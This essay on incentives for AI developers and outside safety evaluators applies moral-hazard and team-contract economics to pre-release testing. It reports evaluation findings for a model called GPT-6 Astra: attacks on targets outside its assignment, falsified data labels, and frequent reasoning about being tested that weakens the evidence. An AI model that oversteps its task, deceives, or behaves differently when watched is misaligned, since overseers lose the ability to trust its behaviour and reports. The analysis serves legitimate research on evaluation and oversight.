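# Incentives for AI developers and outside evaluators who share safety work

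## What developers and outside evaluators do, and which effort stays hidden

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Many also let outside evaluators test their models. An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices; an "auditor" is usually one that checks compliance with a standard. The safety of the released model depends on the work of both developer and evaluator, and neither can fully see what the other did. Economists have long studied similar arrangements in firms, partnerships, insurance and accounting, and they usually predict that both sides do too little. Few of them had AI in mind, so it is unclear how far this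 prediction applies here.

Most specialist evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures what models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests abilities relevant to biological weapons. Commercial firms also do some of this work. Gray Swan runs automated attacks on AI systems, and the consultancy Accenture has agreed to place evaluators with employee-like access inside Anthropic, a large developer. Governments run their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate such work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) as joint guidance. The field is small. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the specialised nonprofits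 and government institutes together have perhaps a few hundred full-time staff, funded by philanthropy, governments and, in some cases, the developers they test.

### One release from start to finish

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company and some of the evaluators have published accounts of what they did before the release.

Some safety work happens during training. OpenAI filtered the data and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training rewards good attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes penalising cheating and unauthorised actions at this stage.

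OpenAI then tested Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the test material had leaked into training, so its staff built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of the company's own risk framework, meaning that with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

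Because of that conclusion, OpenAI had to make fixes before release. It delayed parts of Astra's development, trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators design tests, try to draw out everything the model can do, interpret the results and report them. The design of a test can greatly affect what they find. OpenAI planted decoy targets beside some very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model that was struggling would attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. UK AISI built a simulated exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. There Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, for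 example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. The two sets of results are compatible, since OpenAI warned that its zero covered only two planted services, but the decoy test alone would have given a much more favorable impression of Astra.

Drawing out a model's full abilities, which evaluators call elicitation, takes special access as well as skill. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, because refusals hide what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Interpreting the results also takes judgement. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's written-out reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified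 data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo could have reported only this large improvement, but its staff also noticed that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. They judged that low rates of misbehaviour over so short a period were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Finally, the evaluator reports its findings, sometimes in a few paragraphs of the developer's system card and sometimes in a separate document. The developer fixes what it thinks needs fixing, may test again, and decides whether to release the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a similar cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. This process can work. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American government institutes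 found problems that developers then addressed before release.

### What each side can see of the other

A developer sees how many days the evaluator had, roughly which tests it ran, and the report. Since the model usually runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could also count the queries. None of this shows how hard the evaluator searched. A thousand queries could be a thousand ingenious attempts or small variations on one mediocre idea, and Brundage and colleagues note that adversarial testing depends heavily on the tester's skill. So a report of no serious problems is as consistent with a lazy search as with a safe model. Even a report full of problems only shows that the worst case is at least as bad as what the evaluator found.

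Evaluators conceal some of this work deliberately, because a developer who knew the individual tasks could train its model to pass them. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shows to nobody, withholds solutions and scoring details for its other private tests, and gives developers only summary statistics. This secrecy also makes the evaluator's work harder to check.

The evaluator usually sees a model through the same kind of interface that customers use, along with whatever documents the developer hands over. Evaluators rarely get access to training data or to the model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues also list more mundane problems, including developers updating a model in the middle of an evaluation or swapping in a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, concedes in its account of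 outside assessment that documentation describes how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

Outsiders have even more trouble seeing what the developer left out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks developers' published reports against reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, fully or in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Those reports date from 2025, and practice may have improved since. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also lists safety practices and testing before release among the areas where outsiders lack information. Omissions need not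 be deliberate. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI revised some of the model's scores on health questions because it had configured the original tests wrongly. Readers of the first version would have had little chance of spotting the mistake.

It can also be hard to see how thorough a fix is. Suppose an evaluator sends more than a dozen prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous advice. The developer can repair the underlying weakness, or it can train the model to refuse only those prompts and similar ones. Both repairs pass a retest on the original prompts. For Astra, OpenAI tried to address this by drawing half the prompts in some of its tests from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. The method is sensible, but outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it kept the attacker separate from training.

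### Moral hazard, and what a contract can reach

Hidden effort is work whose amount or quality the other party cannot see or cannot prove in court. Moral hazard is the tendency to do less of this work than is efficient when one bears the burden of it oneself. The term comes from insurance, where a fully insured person has less reason to guard against fire.

Suppose another week of searching would cost an evaluator $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise do $2 million of harm and that the developer would then repair. On average the week prevents $200,000 of harm, four times its cost, so the search is worth doing. But the evaluator bears the whole cost, the harm would fall mostly on other people, and nine times out of ten the report would look the same without the extra week. An evaluator that considers only its own costs will therefore stop early. A developer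 choosing between a deep repair and a shallow one faces a similar tradeoff.

None of this requires dishonesty, and people care about more than their own interests. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) argues that outsiders' incentives are closer to the public interest than those of a developer's own testers, who may go easy on a model to avoid slowing their colleagues down. That seems plausible and should reduce the problem, but it is unlikely to remove it, because even a conscientious evaluator with a few days and limited staff has to decide when to stop looking, and nobody else can check that decision.

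Hidden information is a different problem from hidden effort. A developer may know, before any evaluator arrives, that the questions in a well-known test were in the training data, so a high score means little. Disclosing that fact would solve the problem. How carefully an evaluator reads through 500 transcripts is hidden effort. There is nothing to disclose until someone has done the reading, so the problem is how to give evaluators a reason to do it. The two problems can overlap. A developer who never checked for leaked questions has nothing to disclose because they put in too little effort.

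Economists also distinguish between observable and verifiable effort. Effort is observable if the other party can see it, and verifiable if that party can also prove it to a court. The time an evaluator gets with a model is verifiable, since anyone can count the days. NPR reports that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for Astra and that SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time often needed at 20 or more. A contract could set the number of days and penalize any shortfall. The quality of the search is harder to verify. An engineer at the developer might read the evaluator's transcripts and see that the testers had tried only the obvious tricks. The effort would then be observable, but the engineer would still have to convince a judge of what a competent search looks like, and the field has not agreed on that.

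A contract can depend only on effort that a court can verify. If a clause pays a bonus for a diligent search, a developer who wants to avoid paying the bonus will claim that the search was careless, the evaluator will insist that it was diligent, and the court will have no good way to tell who is right. Both parties can foresee this when they sign, so the clause gives neither of them much reason to behave differently. Contracts therefore specify days worked, numbers of runs, delivery dates and reports, and an evaluator can meet all of these terms while searching badly.

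Effort that a developer can observe but not prove in court still has some effect, because the developer can decline to invite back an evaluator who does shoddy work. Unfortunately, the developer can also drop an evaluator for finding too much. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, and that their contracts are nearly always confidential, so outsiders rarely learn even which verifiable terms they agreed on.

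### Four proposals and two disputed questions

Four main proposals aim to restore the missing effort. Sharing the gains, through a cut of the profits or payment for results, would let each party earn more when the joint work goes well. Penalties, legal liability or money from an outsider could make each party bear the full effect of its own neglect. Paying the evaluator a flat fee, whatever it finds, would remove the reward for a clean report, though it wouldn't reward hard work. The fourth proposal is to make effort easier to observe, for instance by letting evaluators work inside the developer with employee-like access.

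How good each of these looks depends a good deal on two disputed questions. The first is whether the results show who did the work. If a remaining flaw could equally well come from a careless search or a careless repair, nobody knows whom to reward or penalise, but if the two failures leave different evidence, each side can be paid for its own part. The second is whether outside testing adds to the developer's own testing or replaces it. A developer who expects a thorough evaluator may test more carefully to avoid embarrassment, or may test less because someone else will catch the problem.

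## Why sharing one outcome weakens both parties' effort

The standard model of this problem comes from Bengt Holmström. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers people who produce something together and cannot see each other's effort. It shows that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, at least one of them will work less hard than they should, however the group divides the proceeds.

### One party working alone

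Hidden effort need not be a problem when only one party is working. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper for their economics prize, describes a "franchise contract" in which the worker pays the owner a fixed fee and keeps everything the work brings in. This makes the worker the residual claimant, the party who keeps what is left after all fixed payments. A worker who puts in an extra hour keeps everything that hour produces, so nobody needs to monitor the work. This works only if the worker can afford the fee and doesn't mind the risk.

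*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, adds two other cases where hidden effort does no damage. In one, luck plays no part, so a poor result proves that the worker slacked. In the other, luck matters, but some results are so bad that only a slacking worker could have produced them. The owner can punish those results harshly without ever punishing a diligent worker.

This is hard to apply to two parties, because the owner can't sell the same franchise to both. If the developer keeps every dollar of the joint result, none is left for the evaluator.

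### Two parties and one result

The following example is only illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Let *d* be the developer's safety effort and *e* the evaluator's, and suppose that together they produce safety worth

Y = 8d + 4e.

Effort here means anything useful that is costly to provide, such as staff time, computing power or a delayed release. The developer's effort d costs it d²/2 and the evaluator's effort e costs it e²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

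First-best effort is the level of effort from each party that maximizes total benefit minus total cost. Each extra unit of the developer's effort adds 8 to the total benefit, Y, and costs about *d*, so the developer should add effort until *d* = 8. Each extra unit of the evaluator's effort adds 4 and costs about *e*, so the evaluator should stop at *e* = 4. Y is then 64 + 16 = 80, the total cost is 32 + 8 = 40, and the net value is 40.

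The two should also divide the work this way if each could see the other's effort and prove it in court, with each working until its marginal cost equals its marginal contribution. The developer does more because its effort is more productive. Giving it all the work would lower the net value from 40 to 32, because the evaluator's first units of effort cost less than they contribute. A simple contract could pay the developer 50 for d = 8 and the evaluator 30 for e = 4, and pay either of them nothing for less. Neither would then gain by slacking, since the developer keeps 18 after costs and the evaluator keeps 22.

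Suppose that a court can verify Y but not *d* or *e*, and that the parties agree to split Y equally. The developer receives only 4 of the 8 that each unit of its effort adds but pays the whole cost, so it stops at d = 4. The evaluator stops at e = 2 for the same reason. Y falls to 40 and costs fall to 10, leaving a net value of 30. This is a quarter less than the achievable value, even though both parties understand the situation perfectly.

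The two parties might still promise each other efforts of d = 8 and e = 4. Suppose the evaluator keeps its promise. If the developer cuts its effort from 8 to 4, it saves 24 in costs. Y falls by 32, but the developer's share falls by only 16, so it gains 8 by breaking its promise. The evaluator can similarly gain 2 by cutting its effort to e = 2. At d = 4 and e = 2, neither can gain by changing its own effort alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

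Evaluators rarely receive a share of a developer's profits, so for the example to apply to them, "share" might better be read as the fraction of the benefit from a party's extra work that comes back to that party by any route, including fees, reputation and future contracts. An evaluator on a flat fee with nothing else at stake has a share of zero and, in this model, does no work. Real evaluators on flat fees and grants do work, so they must have a reputation to protect, or care about safety, or both.

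### Why no sharing rule works

The developer and the evaluator will each choose the first-best effort only if they receive the full value of each extra unit they contribute. Each would therefore need a 100% share, but they have only 100% to divide between them. Economists call this constraint budget balance, which means the parties divide everything they jointly produce and nothing more. In the example, an unequal split can do somewhat better than 30, but no split reaches 40.

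This argument covers only contracts under which pay changes gradually with the result. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that completes Holmström's proof, calls it a "fake proof" for that reason. The parties might instead write a contract under which pay jumps, such as one with a large bonus if Y reaches 80. Even a tiny shortfall could then cost them the bonus, and a calculation based on gradual changes doesn't apply.

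Border's full proof covers these contracts too. In the example, suppose Y is 79 instead of 80. Either the developer cut its effort from 8 to 7.875, saving about 0.99, or the evaluator cut its effort from 4 to 3.75, saving about 0.97, and nobody can tell which. To deter both, the contract must reduce the developer's pay by at least 0.99 and the evaluator's by at least 0.97 whenever Y is 79, for a total of 1.96. But if the two always divide exactly what they produce, their combined pay falls by only 1, so at least one of them would profit from slacking.

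The same is true of smaller shortfalls. At the first-best level of effort, a party that does slightly less saves almost exactly as much as the value lost. Each party must therefore face a penalty of about that size, so deterring two parties takes combined penalties of nearly twice the lost value, and deterring ten would take nearly ten times.

A jump in the payment rule can strengthen one party's incentive to work while weakening the other's. Suppose the contract fines the developer 10 whenever Y is below 80. Budget balance requires that the fine go to the evaluator, who can then earn 10 by searching slightly less carefully and letting Y fall below 80.

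Border also shows that the parties can reach the first-best if they are willing to throw money away. For example, the contract could pay the developer 45 and the evaluator 30 if Y reaches 80, and pay both of them nothing otherwise. Each earns more than its costs of 32 and 8, and each loses its whole payment if it slacks even a little. But if Y comes out at 79, the contract requires the parties to give up the whole 79. Both would rather share it, so they may tear up the contract unless a budget breaker (an outsider who can take money out of the arrangement or pay it in) holds them to it. It is also an equilibrium for both parties to do nothing, because reaching 80 alone would cost the developer 50 and earn it only 45.

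### The public's stake

So far the two parties have received all of Y between them. This is unrealistic for AI safety, because much of the benefit of preventing a serious cyberattack goes to people who have no contract with either party.

If the two parties instead capture only a quarter of Y and split it equally, each receives an eighth. The developer's effort then falls to 1 and the evaluator's to 0.5. Y is 10, costs are about 0.6, and the net value to society is about 9.4, compared with a possible 40.

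The two parties split their reward equally, and together they receive only a quarter of the public value of their work. Fixing one of these problems leaves the other in place. If an ideal arrangement solved the team problem, so that each party acted as if it received the whole of their joint quarter, then d = 2 and e = 1, and the net value would be 17.5. That is much better than 9.4 but still less than half of what is achievable. If the equal split stayed but the two parties bore the whole public value of their work, for instance through liability, the net value would be 30.

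In this example, the gap between private and public stakes does more damage than the hidden effort between the two parties. This depends on the numbers I chose. If the parties captured more than half of Y, solving the team problem would be worth more than closing that gap. Either way, solving the team problem alone does not protect third parties. A developer and evaluator who cooperate perfectly still pursue their joint interest, which may not include finding a flaw if the discovery would delay a profitable release and the flaw would mostly hurt strangers.

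### The assumptions, and which proposals relax them

Holmström's result depends on several assumptions, and most of the hope for doing better comes from dropping one of them.

The most obvious assumption is that effort is hidden. Giving evaluators employee-like access, or making work easier to observe in other ways, relaxes this assumption. If a court could verify both efforts, *d* and *e*, the simple contract that pays 50 and 30 would work, and the parties would not need to share the result.

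Another assumption is that no money enters or leaves. Penalties, legal liability and outside funding relax this assumption. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), whose motivating example is professional cycling teams, describes an outside budget breaker as a simple solution when hidden effort is the only problem. Cycling teams have a further problem, because each rider privately knows how fit he is that day. Developers also know things about their models that evaluators don't, so the simple solution may not work unchanged for them.

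Holmström also assumes a single period. That assumption no longer fully holds when the parties might sign another contract. Better observation helps in this case too, even if it produces no evidence that a court could use.

Sharing profits doesn't relax any of these assumptions. The theorem is about this kind of arrangement, so supporters of profit sharing can at best hope for a division that loses less than the others. A flat fee doesn't relax the assumptions either, because it is meant to remove the reward for a clean report and the model doesn't include reports.

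The theorem also requires output to be smooth, meaning that a small lapse causes a small loss. Suppose Y were 80 when both parties made their full first-best effort and zero whenever either fell short. An equal split would then sustain full effort, because the developer would earn 40 at a cost of 32 and would lose the entire 40 if it slacked at all. Safety testing does not seem to work this way. Skipping one test usually raises the chance of an accident only slightly, so the expected loss is smooth even when the accident would be sudden and severe.

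A further assumption is that the result is a single number. *Joint Production in Teams* drops this assumption and gives a condition under which parties can generally reach the first-best while dividing exactly what they produce and never owing more than they have. The number of separate measures of output must exceed the number of kinds of effort, summed across the parties, divided by one less than the number of parties. Two parties with one kind of effort each need at least three measures. If the developer chooses how hard to test and how thoroughly to repair, and the evaluator chooses how widely to search and how carefully to interpret, they need at least five. Whether the results of safety work contain that much usable information is part of the dispute over whether results show who did the work.

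Holmström assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, finds that if they dislike risk, schemes that take money out of the team no longer reach the first-best in general, but a balanced budget sometimes can. His "massacre" contract punishes all but one member after a bad result. If nobody knows in advance who will be spared, the risk itself makes the members worse off, even though no money leaves the team. I doubt that any evaluator would sign such a contract.

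Holmström's theorem assumes that the parties can measure Y and base contracts on it. For a released AI model, much of Y consists of accidents that didn't happen, which nobody can count. Real contracts have to use substitutes, such as the number of flaws found, and these add problems that the theorem doesn't include.

### Recent models with the same structure

*Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) derives a result of the same form for personalised AI memory, the record of a person's preferences that an AI service builds up over many conversations and uses to act on that person's behalf. Such a record goes stale, so the person keeps it current by giving feedback and the platform by doing engineering work. The paper assumes that contracts cannot specify either effort item by item, but that everyone can verify how much the record improved. In the simplest version of the model, each unit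 of effort improves the record by a fixed amount and costs rise with the square of effort, so the algebra is the same as in the example above.

Ω is the value to society of one more unit of quality, and T is the part of that value that the person and the platform receive between them. First-best effort requires each of them to have a stake of Ω, for a total of 2Ω. But they have only T to divide, and T is smaller than Ω because the buyers who license the memory keep some of the benefit. If half of the potential buyers take a licence at a single price, and we ignore both the harm to the person's privacy and any private benefits from the memory, Ω is 3/8 and T is 1/4. First-best effort would then need stakes totalling 3/4, three times what is available. Even if the buyers kept nothing, the stakes would total only half of what is needed.

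A second part of their theorem distinguishes the right to money from the right to decide. In a version of the model where the quality of the memory is fixed and the person gets no payment per use, the platform licenses the memory to half the market regardless of how much revenue it shares with the person or how much the exposure harms them. Sharing revenue reduces the platform's profit from every option by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which option is best for the platform. Similarly, giving the evaluator a fixed percentage of the profits shouldn't by itself change which release is most profitable for a developer.

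This is a theoretical preprint checked on simulated data, so it provides no evidence about how much effort real people or platforms withhold. It is useful here mainly because the shortfall remains even though Chen and colleagues assume complete information and perfect records of where each memory came from. They note that the impossibility result covers only balanced-budget schemes that reward effort through shares of the outcome, so it does not apply to verifiable effort, outside subsidies or performance contracts.

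Some experimental evidence also comes from AI agents rather than companies. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave language models a choice between keeping a small reward and paying to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Uncovering the hazard always benefited the team. Malenfant varied the price and the model's share of the team's reward, and calculated that a model maximizing only its own payoff should pay when its share exceeded 0.35 plus the price. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never paying just below the threshold and always paying just above it.

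Anthropic's Fable 5 behaved very differently, paying in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their written explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. But good character may not reliably solve the problem, because Fable's generosity depended heavily on the set-up. In another version, where the agents played the whole game without scripted partners, it paid for the information in only 5.6% of episodes at a price of 0.15 and never at 0.40. I wouldn't infer much about companies from these results, but they illustrate how much Holmström's prediction depends on what the parties care about.

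### The missing model of developers and auditors

No published model seems to treat an AI developer and its auditor as a team producing one shared result, though several recent papers contain parts of such a model.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a company that provides a language model and the competing firms that build products on it. Both sides can pay for additional safety training. The provider may invest too little because its work benefits all the firms, while the fees it negotiates return only part of that benefit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but negotiating separately doesn't produce that investment. This resembles the team problem, but hidden effort is not the cause, since the firms know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate. The second party is also a customer rather than an evaluator. When Tsoy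 considers regulation, he assumes that audits work perfectly at a fixed cost, so the auditor's effort plays no role, and he excludes catastrophic risks.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) analyzes audits of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to comply and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, each without first seeing the other's choice. The two are opponents, because the company risks a fine if the auditor catches it failing to comply. The paper also assumes that the auditor is public-spirited, so its analysis can't explain what would make a less dedicated auditor work hard.

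The paper closest in form to this problem may be *TrustChain-Review* (2026), which is about reviewing code written with AI assistance. A developer chooses between careful and careless work, a reviewer chooses between a careful and a superficial review, and an outside party, the platform, sets rewards and penalties for both. But a code reviewer on a platform is in a very different position from an evaluator who has a few days with an unreleased model and needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next one.

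## The case for sharing profits or paying for results

A developer cannot write an enforceable contract for a careful search, but it can promise payment that depends on the outcome. An evaluator who gains from a good outcome has a reason to search carefully even when nobody is watching, and a developer with a stake in the same outcome has a reason to fix what the evaluator finds. Holmström's theorem rules out a perfect split of the money, but an imperfect one could still get more effort from an evaluator than a flat fee does.

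### The best available split

Take the earlier example, in which Y = 8d + 4e and effort costs the developer d²/2 and the evaluator e²/2. Let *s* be the developer's share of Y, which leaves 1 − s for the evaluator. Each unit of the developer's effort now earns it 8s, so it stops at d = 8s. The evaluator earns 4(1 − s) per unit and stops at e = 4(1 − s). Each party therefore does the same fraction of its first-best effort as its share of the result. Putting these efforts into Y and subtracting the costs gives

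Net value = 64s + 16(1 − s) − 32s² − 8(1 − s)².

This rises with *s* as long as 64 − 80s is positive, so the best share for the developer is s = 64/(64 + 16) = 0.8.

| Developer's share | Developer's effort *d* | Evaluator's effort *e* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 33.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 33.2 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
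| First-best (no split reaches it) | 8.0 | 4.0 | 40.0 |

If the productivities are *a* and *b* instead of 8 and 4, the developer's best share is a²/(a² + b²). Productivity is squared because a more productive party responds more strongly to a given share, and each unit of its response is also worth more. In this family of examples, the best split always preserves at least three quarters of the achievable net value, and the fraction is lowest when the two parties are equally productive.

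The share determines how hard each party works, and a fixed payment can adjust how the gains are divided. Moving from an equal split to 80/20 in the developer's favor earns the developer an extra 11.04 and leaves the evaluator 7.44 worse off, even after counting the effort it saves. If the developer also paid the evaluator a fixed fee of 9, both would be better off than under the equal split.

This is a reasonable case for sharing in general, but a weak one for sharing with evaluators. Under the best split, the evaluator's effort is 0.8, a fifth of the efficient level of 4. Giving the evaluator no share would lower the net value only from 33.6 to 32.

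The result gets worse when the public's stake is included. If the two parties together capture three quarters or less of the public value of their work, the split that is best for society gives the evaluator nothing. Both parties then work so far below the efficient level that any extra share does the most good when it goes to the developer, who is more productive. When they capture only a quarter of that value, giving all of it to the developer produces a net value of 14, compared with about 9.4 under an equal split. These figures depend on how productive each party is, and an evaluator as productive as the developer would get half in every case.

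### What franchises have in common with safety testing

Economists call this situation double-sided moral hazard, meaning that each party to a contract contributes effort the other can't fully observe. Franchising is the standard example. A restaurant chain has to advertise and protect its brand, the local owner has to run the restaurant well, and neither can easily prove that the other has neglected its job. The usual contract gives the chain a fixed percentage of revenue as a royalty and lets the owner keep the rest.

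Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, asked why share contracts are so simple. They showed that a linear contract, in which each party gets a constant percentage of output plus or minus a fixed fee, can be optimal. Suppose luck also affects output, and a developer and an evaluator adopt a complicated schedule of bonuses. If one more dollar of expected output raises the developer's expected pay by 80 cents, it must raise the evaluator's by 20 cents, because they divide all the output between them. A plain 80/20 split would give each party the same incentive as the bonus schedule does, so the complicated schedule gains nothing.

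They also found that tailoring the terms to each partner can bring little or no benefit, which would help explain why chains offer the same royalty to very different owners. In the example above, doubling both productivities likewise leaves the best share at 0.8, and a share ten percentage points off loses only 0.4. A developer would therefore not need precise estimates to choose a sensible split.

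However, the argument does not show that the contract must be linear. Kim and Wang (1998), in *Linear contracts and the double moral-hazard*, point out that a linear contract is only one of many optimal ones when the agent is indifferent to risk. If the agent dislikes risk, the best contract is unique and non-linear. The argument also holds only if both efforts contribute to a single quantity, as in 8d + 4e. That may describe safety work poorly, since a developer's training mostly changes how a model usually behaves, while an evaluator largely searches for rare disasters.

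Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, defend linear shares on different grounds. They assume that whoever assesses the contract doesn't know everything the agent might do. Suppose the agent keeps a quarter of output and can secure an expected 1,000 for itself. Then the other party can expect at least 3,000, whatever the agent does, because its share is always three times as large. A more elaborate contract would lose this guarantee. That seems relevant to evaluation, where nobody can list all the ways to search a model well or badly in advance.

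In Carroll and Bolte's simplest version, one party first decides whether to supply an input that the other needs to produce anything. Access to an unreleased model is such an input. The best contract then gives the second party as large a share as possible while leaving the first just enough to make supplying the input worthwhile. If a developer's only hidden choice were whether to grant access, this would reverse the 80/20 split, and the evaluator should hold most of the stake and pay a fixed fee for it. But developers have many other hidden choices. Carroll and Bolte also assume that neither party can run out of money, whereas a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not buy most of the stake in the safety of a frontier model.

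### When a small share is enough

The rule that the more productive party should get the larger share depends on effort being adjustable. Chen, Castiglioni and Li's *Fair Team Contracts* gives a counterexample in which each of two agents either works or doesn't. Success is worth 1 to the principal who hires them, and working costs either agent 0.05. The first agent's work raises the chance of success by 0.5 and the second's by 0.25. A share of 0.1 is enough to get the first agent to work, because 0.1 × 0.5 covers its cost, but the second needs 0.2. The less productive agent therefore gets the larger share, and both work even though the principal keeps 0.7.

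Some safety work is all-or-nothing in this way. In the earlier example, an extra week of searching costs an evaluator $50,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm on average. An evaluator who receives a quarter of that benefit would break even. If a repair costs the developer $100,000 and prevents $1 million of harm, the developer would break even with a tenth of the benefit. These shares add up to only 35%, so one contract could pay for both.

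Sharing works less well for the less valuable weeks of work. A further week that prevents only $60,000 of harm is still worth doing, but the evaluator would need 83% of the benefit to do it. Sharing can therefore lead the parties to do the most valuable work but still stop too early. Getting that work done would be a real improvement in a field where some of the most valuable tests may not happen at all.

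Nobody can measure Y directly, so a real contract has to share a measurable substitute. The choice of substitute matters more than the percentage each party gets.

### Sharing commercial profit

Profit is the easiest thing to share because accountants already measure it, but sharing it can reward an evaluator for keeping quiet. Suppose a launch would earn the developer 100. The evaluator finds a flaw with a 50% chance of causing harm of 300. The developer would bear 60 of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest. Reporting the flaw would stop the launch.

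If the evaluator says nothing, the developer expects to earn 100 and lose 30, for a profit of 70. The expected harm is 150, so the launch makes society worse off by 50. But an evaluator with 10% of the profit expects to gain 7 by staying silent and nothing by reporting. A larger stake strengthens the incentive to stay silent, since an evaluator with 30% of the profit would expect to gain 21.

Usually the developer could fix the flaw instead of abandoning the launch. The developer and evaluator would together gain from any fix that costs less than 30, including the cost of delay, while society would gain from any fix that costs less than 100. Profit sharing therefore encourages the evaluator to report problems that are cheap to fix, but also to hide expensive ones. It also discourages the evaluator from looking for expensive problems, and a failure to look would be harder to detect than a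 suppressed finding.

In this example, a profit-sharing evaluator would prefer stopping the launch to staying silent only if the developer bore more than 200 of the 300. Profit sharing may work well for flaws that mainly hurt paying customers, such as a model that often deletes their files, because those customers can leave. It works badly for flaws that mainly hurt people who aren't customers.

Making the developer bear most of the harm may not solve the problem if the evaluator shares the gains but not the losses. Suppose the developer would bear 240 of the 300. Its expected profit from launching is now −20, so it would want to know about the flaw. But an evaluator that gets a tenth of any profit and doesn't have to cover losses receives 10 if nothing goes wrong and zero otherwise, so it still expects to gain 5 by staying silent. *Contract choice in agriculture with joint moral hazard in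 effort and risk* (Ghatak and Pandey, 2000) describes a related problem among tenant farmers. When a farmer cannot lose more than he owns, a contract that lets him keep everything above a fixed rent encourages him to choose methods that are too risky for the landlord.

### Deferring payment until the model proves safe

A contract could instead hold back part of the evaluator's fee and pay it after, for example, two years without a serious accident of the kind the evaluator tested for. In the same example, suppose this deferred payment is 10, regardless of the developer's profit. An evaluator that hides the flaw has a 50% chance of losing the payment, so its expected payment is 5. If it reports the flaw and the developer fixes it or cancels the launch, the evaluator gets the full 10.

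The developer has to make the deferred payment even if it cancels the launch. Otherwise, the evaluator would get nothing for reporting a danger and expect 5 from staying silent, which recreates the incentive problem with profit shares. But an evaluator who is paid after a cancellation loses money only if there is an accident, so it has no financial reason to let any launch go ahead and might exaggerate doubtful findings. The contract wouldn't discourage this, though concern for the evaluator's reputation might.

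Deferred payment also works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a careful search costs an extra $50,000 and lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. An evaluator motivated only by money would need a deferred payment of at least $5 million to make the search worthwhile. An evaluator who skipped the extra work would still collect that payment 98% of the time, so it would mostly reward luck. Small organisations would also have to pay their staff during the two-year wait, and they could lose the money because the developer repaired a flaw badly.

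If the developer keeps the withheld money after an accident, an accident that would have cost it 60 costs it only 50. The clause therefore makes the developer slightly less careful, even though it makes the evaluator more careful. This is the budget balance problem again. Sending the forfeited money to someone else would avoid it, but that requires an outsider.

### Paying for each flaw found

Rewards for flaws are quicker and less dependent on luck. An evaluator can demonstrate a flaw before the model causes any harm, and a reward gives the evaluator a direct reason to report it. In the earlier example, where a week's work costs $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a serious flaw, a reward of $500,000 would cover the cost on average.

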